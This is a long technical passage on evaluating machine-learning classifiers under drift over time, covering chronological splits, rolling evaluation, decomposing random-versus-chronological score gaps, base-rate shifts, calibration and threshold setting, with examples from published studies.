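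Pendlebury and colleagues measured how much retraining improves Android malware classifiers. Without updates, Drebin had an AUT of 0.577 over 24 months and MaMaDroid 0.317. With monthly retraining on all new apps, their AUTs rose to 0.818 and 0.679. A forward test of the fixed classifiers would therefore have badly underestimated the performance of a service that could retrain this way.

Few services could do this retraining, because it required labels for 71,988 apps. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, labelling the apps for a two-year test would take 900 days. Labelling only the 1% of apps about which the classifier was least certain required 709 labels, or nine days of work, and raised the AUTs to 0.708 and 0.456.

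### Rolling evaluation

To imitate monthly retraining, the builders can repeat the chronological test at several cutoffs, a method called rolling evaluation or walk-forward validation. They train on months 1 to 6 and test on month 7, then train on months 1 to 7 and test on month 8, and continue to month 12. At each step they must redo everything that depends on the data, including choosing the threshold. In the example above, this gives 6% at every step, which is the correct figure for a filter that the builders refit each month. Because they test a different filter each month, the method assesses their routine for producing filters.

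The builders can let the training period grow, as here, or drop the oldest month each time they add a new one. The choice should match how they will retrain in practice.

Li proves a limit on all such schemes. Let α be the smallest share of the data that any of the training runs uses, and β the share that the tests cover between them. If training data always come before test data, then

α + β ≤ 1.

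The run that tests the earliest test month can train only on the months before it, and no run tests those months. Testing more of the past therefore leaves at least one run with less training data. If outcomes take a time H to settle, there must also be a gap of H between the training data and the test month. The share of the record that is tested and the share that the earliest run trains on can then add up to at most 1 − H/T, where T is the length of the whole record.

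Rolling evaluation with a growing training period reaches the limit. In the twelve-month example, α and β are both one half, the same as for a single split after month 6. But the six rolling runs train on 6 to 11 months of data, or 8.5 on average, while the single split trains on 6.

A scheme can exceed the limit only by training on data from after some of the test cases. Cross-validation over unbroken stretches of time, with a gap on both sides of each test period, does this. Li shows that the leak shrinks as the gap grows if distant parts of the record are nearly independent. But the gap can't prevent leaks from lasting changes. If the parcel scam ran all summer, a filter tested on May messages but trained on July messages has already trained on many examples of it.

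### Many messages from few months

Chronological tests often look more precise than they are. Suppose the three test months contain 30,000 messages and the filter gets 7% of them wrong. The formula for independent cases gives a standard error of 0.15 percentage points and a 95% interval from 6.7% to 7.3%. That interval is valid for those three months, but the owner wants to know the error rate in other months, which may differ because of events that affect thousands of messages at once, such as a new scam or an election.

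If the monthly error rate varies around its long-run average with standard deviation σ, and the test covers m unrelated months with n messages in total, divided equally between them, then approximately

SE² = σ²/m + p(1 − p)/n.

With σ = 2 points and m = 3, the first term alone leaves 2/√3, or about 1.2 points, however many messages the months contain. Adding messages reduces only the second term:

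| Test data | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 3,000 messages from 3 months | 1.25 points |
| 30,000 messages from 3 months | 1.16 points |
| 3,000 messages from 12 months | 0.74 points |

Spreading the same 3,000 labels over a year reduces the standard error more than labelling ten times as many examples from one quarter. Neighbouring months often resemble each other, and when they do, three consecutive months contain even less information than the formula implies. These standard errors are for the long-run average error rate. The standard error for the error rate in a particular future month is larger, about 2.3 points, because that month will also deviate from the average.

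The builders also don't know σ. If they estimate it from the same three months, a 95% interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. If the estimate were 2 points, the interval would run from about 2% to 12%.

Ozbek and colleagues avoid this false precision by treating each attack campaign as one independent case, however many time windows it contains. They also trained their detectors repeatedly with different random seeds but don't count these runs as further evidence about new attacks.

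Comparisons between two classifiers have the same weakness. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* compares methods over five test periods by resampling, and warns that the share of resamples favouring one method reaches its maximum whenever that method wins all five periods. If the periods are independent and there are no ties, one of two equally good methods would win all five in one comparison out of 16.

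### Temporal luck

Chow and colleagues use the term "temporal luck" for the effect of a fortunate choice of dates. A classifier may do well because the training year was unusually informative, or because little changed the following year. To measure this effect, they trained five malware classifiers on each year from 2014 to 2017 and tested them on the next year. They used two data sets, both of which meet the three TESSERACT constraints. The results for four of the classifiers on Transcendent, the more variable data set, were as follows.

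| Classifier | AUT 2015 | AUT 2016 | AUT 2017 | AUT 2018 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| RAMDA | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

MalScan had the lowest AUT of the four classifiers in 2015 and 2016 and the highest in 2018. A researcher with data from only 2017 and 2018 could have trained on apps older than every test app and still reported MalScan as the best of the four. On the other data set, APIGraph, the scores of most classifiers varied less from year to year.

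Chow and colleagues propose reporting A-AUT, the mean and standard deviation of the AUT over several chronological splits, and giving the separate results when the means are close. They surveyed 42 Android malware data sets and found that researchers had tested only seven on more than one chronological split.

The four-year average is clearly better than a single split, but four years are still a small sample. Chow and colleagues conclude that Drebin performs slightly better than DeepDrebin, by 0.72 to 0.70. Drebin's yearly leads were 0.02, 0.01, 0.08 and −0.02, so the average lead is about as large as its standard error, and most of it comes from 2017. Drebin's results also varied less, but with four values for each classifier, that difference could be luck too.

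## Why the two scores differ, and by how much

Suppose the filter classifies 92% of a random test set correctly but only 82% of a chronological one. The late messages may be harder for any filter, perhaps because they are shorter or more ambiguous. Or this filter may do badly on them because it had no training messages from those months. Both explanations fit the two scores, so the builders need a third score to distinguish between them.

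Call the random score R and the chronological score C. Now train a second filter on a set of the same size that includes messages from the late months, and let M (for mixed) be its score on the late messages. Then

R − C = (R − M) + (M − C).

R − M measures the change in difficulty, since M is a filter's score on the late messages when it has trained on others like them. M − C is the drop in score caused by having no training data from the late months. If M is 90%, greater difficulty accounts for 2 of the 10 points and missing training data for the other 8.

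If M − C is large, retraining on newer messages should help. If R − M is large, retraining won't bring the score back to 92%, and the builders would need better features or a better model.

### Measuring the mixed score

The service's labelled messages run from January to June, and the chronological test trains on January to April. To measure M as well, the builders can set aside half of the messages from May and June as a common test set. They train one filter on January to April and a second on an equally large random sample of all the messages outside the test set. If all months are the same size, a fifth of the second filter's training messages come from May and June.

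M depends on that share and would probably be higher if the share were two fifths instead of one fifth, so M − C has no single correct value for a given collection. M also slightly overestimates what retraining can achieve, because some of the second filter's training messages are later than the messages it is tested on.

Leakage raises M too, if related messages from May and June end up in both the mixed training set and the test set. The builders can check for this by training a third filter on a mixed set that shares no senders or campaigns with the test set. If its score is M′, then

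M − C = (M − M′) + (M′ − C),

where M − M′ is the effect of the related messages. In Gurov's study of code lines, most of the gap between the file split and the forward test disappeared once he kept commits together.

M and C come from the same test messages, which makes their difference more precise than the difference between R and C. Let a be the share of test messages that only the mixed filter gets right, and b the share that only the other filter gets right. Then M − C = a − b, with a standard error of

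√((a + b − (a − b)²)/n).

With 2,000 test messages, a = 11% and b = 3%, the difference is 8 points and its standard error is 0.8 points. If the builders had measured M and C on two separate sets of 2,000 messages, the standard error would be 1.1 points.

### Wild-Time

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) published all three scores for six tasks in *Wild-Time*. They trained models on early periods, measured R on held-out cases from the same periods, and measured C on later cases. For M, they merged the training data from all periods and tested on the same later cases. The scores below are accuracies in per cent, except for hospital deaths, where they are AUCs multiplied by 100.

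| Task | R | M | C | R − M | M − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from US yearbook photos, 1930–2013 | 98.0 | 94.6 | 79.5 | 3.4 | 15.1 |
| Land use from satellite images, 2002–2017 | 58.1 | 57.8 | 54.1 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Topic of news headlines, 2012–2018 | 79.4 | 78.1 | 70.4 | 1.3 | 7.7 |
| Field of research papers from titles, 2007–2022 | 53.8 | 52.1 | 45.9 | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| Death in hospital, 2008–2019 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 72.9 | −0.1 | 18.1 |
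| Readmission to hospital, 2008–2019 | 73.0 | 57.2 | 61.3 | 15.8 | −4.1 |

In five of the six tasks, M − C is much larger than R − M. Yao and colleagues conclude that harder cases in the late periods don't explain the drops in any of the six. Their readmission results are evidence against this, since the model trained with late data did worse on the late cases than the model trained without any (M − C = −4.1). C varied by about 3.5 points between training runs for this task, so the difference may be noise, but there is no sign that late data helped. One possible cause of the large R − M for readmission is a base-rate shift, because label shares change over time in all these data sets and accuracy depends on them.

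The values of M are less certain than the others. For the yearbook photos, the paper gives C as 79.5% in one comparison and 82.0% in the comparison with M. Using 82.0% would reduce M − C to 12.6 points. If merging the periods made the training sets larger, part of M − C also comes from the extra data.

The mixed training data may even have contained test cases. For a drug-binding data set that Yao and colleagues left out of the benchmark, the published counts show that the test set for each late year included the cases reserved for training in that year. If a mixed model had been trained on those reserved cases, four fifths of its test cases would have been in its training data. If the six tasks were set up the same way, M could be too high, but a model that had memorised its test cases should have scored well above R, and none did.

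The two hospital tasks are a medical example of the gap. They use MIMIC-IV, a public database of US hospital admissions that gives dates only to within three years to protect patients' privacy. The models trained on data from 2008 to 2013. They used each admission's diagnosis and treatment codes to predict whether the patient would die in hospital, in one task, or return within 15 days, in the other.

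The AUC for predicting deaths fell from 0.91 to 0.73, but the 0.73 is an average of three training runs with a standard deviation of 0.09. Changes in record-keeping may explain part of the drop. US hospitals replaced their system of diagnosis codes in October 2015, within the test period, and an unfamiliar code makes an ordinary patient's record differ from those in the training data. Training on data from the late period would remove that problem, which fits the high M.

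### Comments before and during the pandemic

Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, kept the two training sets the same size. They used reader comments that a large German newspaper received between November 2018 and June 2020. Moderators had rejected 16,850 of the 256,173 comments, and the classifiers had to predict which ones. The researchers dropped most of the accepted comments at random to make the two classes equally large overall.

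The researchers trained one classifier on comments from before the last eight months and another on the same number of comments from the whole period. They tested both on comments from the last eight months, excluding any used to train the second classifier.

| Month | F1, trained on whole period (M) | F1, trained on earlier months (C) | M − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.693 | 0.655 | 0.038 |
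| December | 0.672 | 0.621 | 0.051 |
| January 2020 | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.010 |
| February | 0.636 | 0.593 | 0.043 |
| March | 0.642 | 0.525 | 0.117 |
| April | 0.617 | 0.532 | 0.085 |
| May | 0.624 | 0.537 | 0.087 |
| June | 0.572 | 0.473 | 0.099 |

Over the eight months combined, M was 0.632 and C was 0.590, a difference of 0.042. The monthly difference averaged 0.036 through February and 0.097 from March, when commenters began discussing the pandemic. The word "corona" appeared 3,019 times in March and April but was absent from the earlier months used to train the classifier.

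From November to June, C fell by 0.182 and M by 0.121, so about two thirds of the decline also affected a classifier that had trained on comments from those months. Someone with only the C column would probably have blamed the whole decline on outdated training data. But M may not measure difficulty alone here. Justen and colleagues point out that only 32.7% of the second classifier's training comments came from the last eight months, and they suspect that the older ones hurt its performance.

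They also divided the comments into five blocks of four months, trained a classifier on each block and tested it on all the others. F1 fell by up to 0.31 on later blocks but hardly at all on earlier ones. They suggest that news vocabulary accumulates, because reports on an old story keep using its words. If so, the order of training and test data matters as well as the time between them. The results for malware were different in the first TESSERACT study, where both classifiers also lost accuracy on apps older than their training data, though less than on later apps.

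### Repeated events, people and devices

The largest published gaps come from data in which the same event or source produces many cases. In *It's about Time*, Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023) retested rumour detectors on four collections of social media posts that other researchers had usually split at random. The table gives the results for BERT, a pretrained language model they trained further on each collection. A near-copy is a test post that differs from a training post by only two or three words.

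| Collection | Posts used | F1, random | F1, chronological | Near-copies, random | Near-copies, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 15 | 742 | 87.9 | 52.9 | 23% | 2% |
| Twitter 16 | 410 | 91.5 | 47.2 | 31% | 7% |
| PHEME | 5,802 | 84.8 | 73.7 | 16% | 3% |
| Weibo | 4,664 | 91.2 | 87.5 | 14% | 4% |

Guessing would give an F1 of about 50 on the two small Twitter collections, so BERT learned nothing from them that helped with later rumours.

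The near-copies account for little of the gap. In the random test on Twitter 15, BERT got 137 of 149 posts right, including all 35 near-copies. Without the near-copies, it got 102 of 114 right, or 89%, which is still far above the 57% it reached in the chronological test. The most likely reason the other posts were easier is that they concern the same stories as the training posts, in different words. Mu and colleagues observe that most posts about a given rumour appear within a very short time, so a random split spreads them over training and test data, while a chronological split mostly keeps them together.

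PHEME allows a direct check because each of its posts belongs to one of nine news events. When the researchers held out one event at a time and trained on all the others, whatever their dates, BERT's F1 was 70.7, slightly below the chronological score of 73.7. Mixing dates therefore gave no advantage once the events were separate, so the 11-point gap between the random and chronological scores probably comes from events shared between the training and test sets. Mu and colleagues attribute the gaps to drift, but a classifier can do badly on a new event even if rumours in general haven't changed.

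Another problem with Twitter 16 is that its rumours and non-rumours come from different periods, which breaks the TESSERACT rule that both classes should cover the same dates. The researchers therefore had to sort each class by date separately and test on the latest fifth of each. If the rumours are the older class, the latest of them are closest in time to the earliest non-rumours in the training data, and a classifier that relies on the period will mislabel them. This could explain an F1 below 50, but Weibo has the same defect and the gap between its two scores is small.

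Network data also contain many repeated sources. Jerabek, Luxemburk and colleagues (2025), in *When Simple Model Just Works*, used a classifier that gives each connection the label of the most similar training connection, judged by the sizes, directions and timing of their first packets. On a collection of encrypted look-ups of internet addresses, it was 98.7% accurate with a random split. Accuracy fell to 79.6% when the training and test sets came from different servers, even though the two sets were not separated in time.

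Jerabek and colleagues accept repeated connections in a test if the repeats would also occur in practice. Many would, because programs send the same requests over and over and produce identical sequences of packets.

The largest figure for sensor data also comes from a change of source. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) reports on models trained to locate a person in a former German silver mine from a phone's magnetic field readings. It compares 112 model configurations on three kinds of split. The score is precision, averaged over 95 classes that each combine a location with a walking direction.

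| Test data | Median precision |
|---|---|
| Random windows from the same recordings | 0.99 |
| A phone absent from the training data | 0.80 |
| A person and a phone absent from the training data | 0.53 |

For the same configuration, the random score was higher than the score on a new phone by a median of 0.14, and higher than the score with a new person by a median of 0.41. All these recordings came from the same measurement campaign, so the passing of years did not contribute to the 0.41 gap. Much of that gap comes from leakage. The models classify short windows of readings, and neighbouring windows can share up to 99.86% of their readings, so a random split puts near-copies of most test windows into the training data.

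### The speed of drift

Jerabek and colleagues also tested their classifier on 102 web services, using 153 million connections collected over four consecutive weeks. With a random split, it was 79.4% accurate. In another test, they trained it on only the first week and tested it on the following weeks.

| Test week | Accuracy | Gap to random split |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 75.5% | 3.9 points |
| Third | 71.9% | 7.5 points |
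| Fourth | 71.0% | 8.4 points |

Accuracy on the satellite images in Wild-Time fell about as much in two years as accuracy on these connections did in a week. Google changed the security certificates of most of its services in the second week, which altered the traffic that the classifier relied on. With only three test weeks, it's hard to know how far accuracy would have fallen in a month without such an event.

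*SEROA* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop of about 15 points on encrypted traffic recorded over roughly eleven months. The task was to assign each connection to one of five types of service, such as media streaming. Three pretrained models each had a macro-F1 above 90% on a random split, but about 75% when trained on connections before 6 May 2021 and tested on those after it. The study included only applications with enough data both before and after that date, so the gap doesn't come from applications that appeared later.

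The researchers then froze the pretrained part of each model and trained only its final layer. In the chronological test, macro-F1 fell to between 20% and 50%. Liu and colleagues take this as further evidence that the pretrained models depend on training and test data from the same period. But their comparison doesn't include frozen models on a random split. A frozen model has far fewer adjustable parameters and might do badly on a random split too, so the extra drop could have little to do with time.

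They also show that, for all five types of service, the connections' features differ more between training and test data with the chronological split than with the random one. This confirms that the traffic changed, but not that the change caused the whole drop in score. They report no mixed score, and a random split may also put related connections in both the training and test data.

In the mine study, Platte and colleagues retested their old models on new recordings after 34 months, a longer interval than either of these traffic studies covers. The best type of model had originally scored 0.66 on recordings by a person absent from the training data. It scored 0.42 on the new recordings by the same person, counting only the 42 classes still accessible.

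Even this 23-point drop has causes other than time. In the later campaign, the person carried a phone that hadn't existed during the first, and the researchers had to reconstruct the positions of the markers that separate one location from the next. If they also count a neighbouring location as correct, the score rises to 0.64, which leaves a drop of 2 points. They consider 2 points too optimistic an estimate of the effect of changes in the magnetic signatures, and conclude that these changes account for at most 23 points.

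A model trained on one week of recordings may stay accurate longer than a model trained on a year of another kind of data. A time interval is therefore hard to interpret without some idea of how often the source of the data changes.

### The size of the data set

Mu and colleagues suggest that the passage of time may matter more for small data sets. On their two Twitter collections, which have a few hundred posts each, the two scores differ by 35 and 44 points, compared with 11 and 4 on the two larger data sets. A plausible explanation is that a small collection may cover only a few dozen stories, which is few enough for a classifier to memorise who or what each one is about, but too few for it to learn what rumours have in common.

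Four collections can't settle the question, because they also differ in language, subject and how researchers assembled them. A better test varies only the size. Yao and colleagues did this for another purpose when they trained their models on 30% of the cases from each period instead of 90%.

| Task | R − C with 90% of the data | R − C with 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Yearbook photos | 18.5 | 16.9 |
| Satellite images | 4.0 | 1.1 |
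| Research papers | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| Death in hospital | 18.0 | 18.5 |
| Readmission to hospital | 11.7 | 15.2 |

The table leaves out the news headlines because the model trained on 30% of them was only 16% accurate even on the early period. In the other tasks, the gap grew twice and shrank three times. Training on less data lowered both R and C, so the two scores mostly moved together.

These reduced sets still contain thousands of cases, so the result doesn't rule out an effect in a collection of 400 posts. But it suggests that the number of cases matters less than the number of separate events or sources. A random 30% of a year's headlines still covers most of that year's big stories, whereas a collection of 400 posts may never have covered more than a handful.

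Small test sets also make the gap uncertain. The chronological test on Twitter 16 had 82 posts. At an accuracy of 59%, the standard error would be about 5 points if the posts were independent, but it is probably larger because posts about the same rumour are related. Sampling error is still too small to explain a gap of 44 points, but it could account for a gap of 5 or 10 points on a collection of this size.

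### Small and reversed gaps

Time made almost no difference in one data set that Yao and colleagues examined. The task was to predict precipitation level, in nine classes, from 123 weather measurements. A model trained on October to April was 46.1% accurate on the following May to August, and a model trained on data from all these months was 47.6% accurate on the same test. M − C was therefore only 1.5 points, although the first model was trained and tested in different seasons. The relation between air pressure, humidity and rain is probably much the same in every month, and each month had over half a million cases from many places.

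The gap can also depend on the model. On Weibo, a simple classifier based on word counts dropped from an F1 of 90.1 to 77.9, while BERT dropped only from 91.2 to 87.5. BERT may have learned more general signs of a rumour. But Mu and colleagues note that the pretrained models are newer than all four collections, so their training text may have covered the later rumours too. If so, the chronological split did not fully keep later events out of BERT's training, which partly explains its small drop.

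A classifier can be out of date even when R and C are close. Suppose a service starts to reject very short messages in May, and the remaining ones are easier to classify. A filter might then have R = 88%, M = 93% and C = 88%. R and C are equal because the easier messages raise the filter's score by five points (R − M = −5) and the lack of recent training data lowers it by five (M − C = 5).

With a slightly larger change in difficulty, the gap reverses. If M were 95% and C 90%, the chronological score would be two points higher than the random one, and retraining could still gain up to five points. Late data can be easier in practice. In the yearbook dataset, models trained on photos from before 1970 did better on photos from the early 1990s than on ones from the early 1980s, perhaps because hairstyles had become more like the older ones.

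### Which gaps get published

Researchers who study drift need data that drift, and this affects which comparisons exist. Yao and colleagues included a data set only if it showed a large drop in performance between early and late periods. They left out the precipitation data because the gap was too small, and the drug-binding data because the change was too sudden. The average gap in their benchmark therefore reflects how they selected data sets as well as how much real data drift.

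Other studies have milder forms of the same problem. The German comments happen to span the start of the pandemic. Jerabek and colleagues chose a collection in which earlier researchers had already found a steep loss of accuracy, and Liu and colleagues measured the gap to motivate a new method for closing it. All of these researchers would have had less reason to publish a gap of one point, though that doesn't make their measurements wrong.

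This objection applies less to the rumour study, which used the four most popular collections in its field and reported every result. The random score was higher each time, by 4 to 44 points for BERT. That range is so wide that subtracting a typical difference from a random score would be of little use. The messaging service would learn more by measuring R, M and C on its own messages, with several cut-off dates.

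## Why ranking, thresholds and calibration age differently

R, M and C can each be an accuracy, an F1 or an AUC, and the choice of metric affects how large the gaps between them look. When people call a filter accurate, they may mean that it ranks harmful messages above harmless ones, that its threshold is in the right place, or that its probabilities match observed frequencies. Any one of these properties can get worse while the others don't.

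EuroSCORE, a model that estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, continued to rank patients well while its calibration worsened. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk was 7.6% and only 2.8% died. The AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. Surgeons could still use the score to identify the patients at greatest risk, but the predicted risks were too high to tell a patient their chance of dying.

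Van Calster and colleagues consider calibration generally more vulnerable than ranking to change over time. One likely reason is that many changes shift the risk of all cases in the same direction. Better anaesthesia, for example, lowers nearly every patient's risk, which makes the model's old probabilities too high but leaves the patients in about the same order.

### A fall in the base rate

Suppose the filter catches 90% of harmful messages and flags 1% of harmless ones. It checks 100,000 messages before a pure base-rate shift, when 2% of messages are harmful, and another 100,000 after it, when 0.5% are harmful.

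| | Base rate 2% | Base rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 1,800 of 2,000 | 450 of 500 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 980 of 98,000 | 995 of 99,500 |
| Precision | 65% | 31% |
| Accuracy | 98.8% | 99.0% |

Accuracy rises because the filter is wrong about 10% of harmful messages but only 1% of harmless ones, and there are now more harmless ones. The AUC does not change at all. Precision falls by half because, with a base rate of π, the odds that a flagged message is harmful are

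π/(1 − π) × (share of harmful messages flagged)/(share of harmless messages flagged).

The second factor is 90 in both columns, while the first falls to about a quarter of its old value. To bring precision back to 65%, the owner has to raise the threshold until the second factor is about 366. At that threshold, the filter catches 77% of harmful messages instead of 90%, if the scores of both classes are normally distributed with the same spread.

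The probabilities need the same correction. If they were well calibrated at the old base rate, the owner can multiply the odds of every score by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old, which is 0.246 here. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, which become about 1 to 1, or a probability of 50%. The correction doesn't change the order of the messages. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* shows this pattern in simulations with a rising or falling event rate. A model without updates ranked patients as well as updated ones, but its average prediction drifted increasingly far from the truth.

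Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested a correction of this kind on 30 medical image tasks. They calibrated neural networks on one mix of classes and tested them on mixes in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration error generally grew with the imbalance, and thresholds tuned on the original mix did not carry over to the new ones. Temperature scaling, a popular method that divides all raw scores by a single number, did not solve the problem. Adding a constant for each class and weighting the classes by their expected frequencies kept the calibration error close to zero. On the two-class tasks, it also cut the error rate by a quarter on average, compared with no recalibration.

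This correction needs an estimate of the new base rate but no new labels. However, Godau and colleagues created the shift by drawing the classes in different proportions from the same images, so the images within each class stayed the same. The messaging service can't assume this, because when the number of scams changes, the scams themselves often change too.

A base-rate shift can also distort a comparison between two classifiers at a fixed threshold. In *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026), a new method appeared to raise F1 by 0.089 on diabetes data where positives were more common in the test population than in the training one. The gain disappeared when the older method's threshold was also chosen on the training population.

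### The internal-wave detector

The Internal Waves Service searches radar images from the Sentinel-1 satellites for internal solitary waves, which travel below the sea surface and leave bands of rougher and smoother water above them. A neural network flags images and experts check them. In *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers*, Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) chose a threshold of 0.935 on development data so that the network would find at least 80% of the waves. They then scored a sealed test set of 30,740 images once. This set resembles a random test set because its images come from the same collection as the training images and often show the same places.

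They also tested the unchanged network on 11,843 images that experts last judged about ten days after the collection was frozen. Both columns below assume that 5% of images contain a wave. Average precision is the mean precision across all thresholds, each weighted by how many more waves the network finds there than at the next higher threshold.

| | Sealed test | Later verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.993 | 0.987 |
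| Average precision | 0.944 | 0.890 |
| False positive rate at 0.935 | 0.34% | 1.0% |
| Precision at 0.935 | 92.7% | 81.0% |

The false positive rate tripled while the AUC barely changed. The AUC is an average over all the wave-free images, and only about another 0.7% of them now scored above the threshold. Even if those images had moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top, the AUC would have fallen by only 0.007. Precision depends heavily on those few images because the network flags few others by mistake.

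Average precision, which doesn't depend on the threshold, also fell, so the order near the top of the ranking must have got worse, even though Pinelo and colleagues conclude that the threshold failed but the ranking still worked. A higher threshold could restore the precision of 92.7%, but the network would probably find fewer waves than it did on the sealed test. The check covers only one period, and it dates images by when experts judged them, so some of the change may come from which images the experts reviewed later.

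The network then went into use, and between 22 July and 28 August 2026 experts reviewed 41,906 of the images it had scored. The AUC was 0.933, precision was 79%, and the network found 67% of the waves. The precision is similar to that in the earlier check, but 19% of these images contained waves. The published counts imply a false positive rate of about 4%. With the same detection rate, precision would be only about 47% if 5% of the images contained waves.

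Some of this decline may be due to selection. The experts' queue favours high-scoring images, so the wave-free images they reviewed were probably harder than average, which raises the false positive rate and lowers the AUC. Still, changing the threshold could not have restored the sealed test's results on these images, because it doesn't affect the ranking.

### Clicks on advertisements

Advertising systems often set bids by multiplying the predicted probability of a click by the value of a click, so they need good calibration as well as good ranking. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, measured both on Avazu, a log of 40.4 million advertisement displays over ten days in October 2014. He trained a logistic regression and two neural networks, DeepFM and DCN-v2, on five days and tested them on the next four. He repeated this with a cutoff one day later, and also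 used a random split of all ten days.

He measures calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions of similar size and averages across groups the gap between the mean prediction and the observed click rate. The table compares the random test with the first test day after each cutoff.

| | AUC gap (random minus chronological), first cutoff | AUC gap, second cutoff | Random ECE as share of chronological, first cutoff | Random ECE share, second cutoff |
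|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0135 | −0.0002 | 55% | 52% |
| DeepFM | 0.0139 | 0.0008 | 55% | 96% |
| DCN-v2 | 0.0141 | −0.0009 | 74% | 117% |

At the first cutoff, two of the three models looked nearly twice as well calibrated on the random test as on the next day's data. This result is reliable only for logistic regression. When Liu retrained the models with other random seeds, logistic regression's calibration error on the random test stayed between 55% and 62% of its next-day error, while the range was 55% to 89% for DeepFM and 58% to 104% for DCN-v2.

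The AUC gap almost disappeared at the second cutoff. Part of the gap at the first cutoff may come from the amount of training data, because the random split had 20% more training cases there but only 1% more at the second. For logistic regression, the calibration gap remained even where the AUC gap was gone, so a matching AUC doesn't show that a model will be well calibrated on future data.

Liu also reports log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. It combines ranking and calibration, but it also depends on the base rate. A model that knows only the share of displays that lead to a click, π, and predicts π every time has a log loss of

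H(π) = −π ln π − (1 − π) ln(1 − π),

which is smaller when clicks are rarer. On 28 October, the third test day after the first cutoff, logistic regression had a log loss of 0.373, compared with 0.399 on the random test. It seemed to do better on the future than on its own period. But the click rate was 15.2% that day and 17.0% in the whole log.

Liu corrects for this by dividing the log loss by H(π). The result is about 0.875 for 28 October and 0.874 for the random test, so the apparent advantage came from the lower click rate. On the first test day after that cutoff, the corrected value is 0.888, so the base rate does not fully explain the disadvantage measured that day.

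### Recalibration

Recalibration changes the probabilities but keeps the cases in the same order, apart from possible ties. The simplest version adds one constant, the intercept, to the log odds of every prediction, as in the base-rate correction above. Platt scaling also multiplies the log odds by a slope, which helps if the predictions are too extreme or too cautious. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. *Learning from drops*, a review of blood tests for cancer, recommends adjusting the intercept if the average risk is off, adjusting the slope too if the spread is wrong, and re-estimating the model coefficients if the relation between inputs and outcome has changed.

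In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) fitted a score to a 2015 survey of US school students to estimate whether a student had reported a suicide attempt in the past year. They then applied it unchanged to four later surveys. The AUC, which measures how well the score ranks students by risk, stayed between 0.852 and 0.860 through 2023, but the score overestimated the average risk in three of the four surveys.

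They then compared repairs, each time using 1,000 newly labelled students and testing on others. They counted a result as well calibrated if the slope was between 0.9 and 1.1 and the remaining intercept error was at most 0.10. An error of 0.10 would turn a predicted risk of 10% into about 9% or 11%.

| Repair | Well calibrated, range over four surveys | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept only | 76–88% of runs | 0.850–0.859 |
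| Intercept and slope | 66–84% | 0.848–0.857 |
| Refitting the whole model | 22–70% | 0.842–0.847 |

With 2,000 labels, the intercept correction succeeded in 92% to 100% of runs. Those samples typically contained 157 to 225 attempts, which fits the rule of thumb cited by Van Calster and colleagues that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller class. If 1% of messages are harmful, the messaging service would have to label 10,000 to 20,000 random messages to find 100 to 200 harmful ones. In 2021, the score was already well calibrated, so correcting it with small samples only added noise.

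The fresh data also have to cover enough time. Liu recalibrated his models on the six hours before each test period, and calibration got worse in 14 to 17 of 48 cases, depending on the seed. For example, logistic regression underestimated the click rate by 0.7 points on the evening of 28 October but overestimated it by 0.3 points the next day. Recalibrating on the evening's data raised predictions that were already too high, and the ECE rose from 0.0054 to 0.0112.

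When the first day after each cutoff is excluded, six hours of data made calibration worse in 13 to 17 of 36 cases, twelve hours in 3 to 5, and a full day in 9 to 11. Twelve hours contain about 1.9 million displays, but a sample of 93,000 spread over them achieved 88% of the improvement, while the same number from a single hour achieved almost none. The messaging service would probably do better with labels from a whole week than with the same number from the previous night, though the best period will differ between applications.

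### A new threshold

Suppose the owner wants the filter to flag at most 1% of harmless messages. The owner could take a fresh sample of harmless messages and choose the lowest threshold that flags no more than 1% of them. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) simulated this method with a 5% limit. About half of the thresholds exceeded the limit in the wider population, because sampling error is about as likely to make the threshold too low as too high.

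Tong and colleagues add a safety margin. They take n harmless messages held out from training and set the threshold so that only m of them score above it. The probability that the true false positive rate exceeds a limit α is then at most the probability of m or fewer successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability α. With 2,000 messages and a limit of 1%, the owner can be 95% confident of staying within the limit if the threshold flags no more than 12 of them, instead of the 20 that the obvious method allows.

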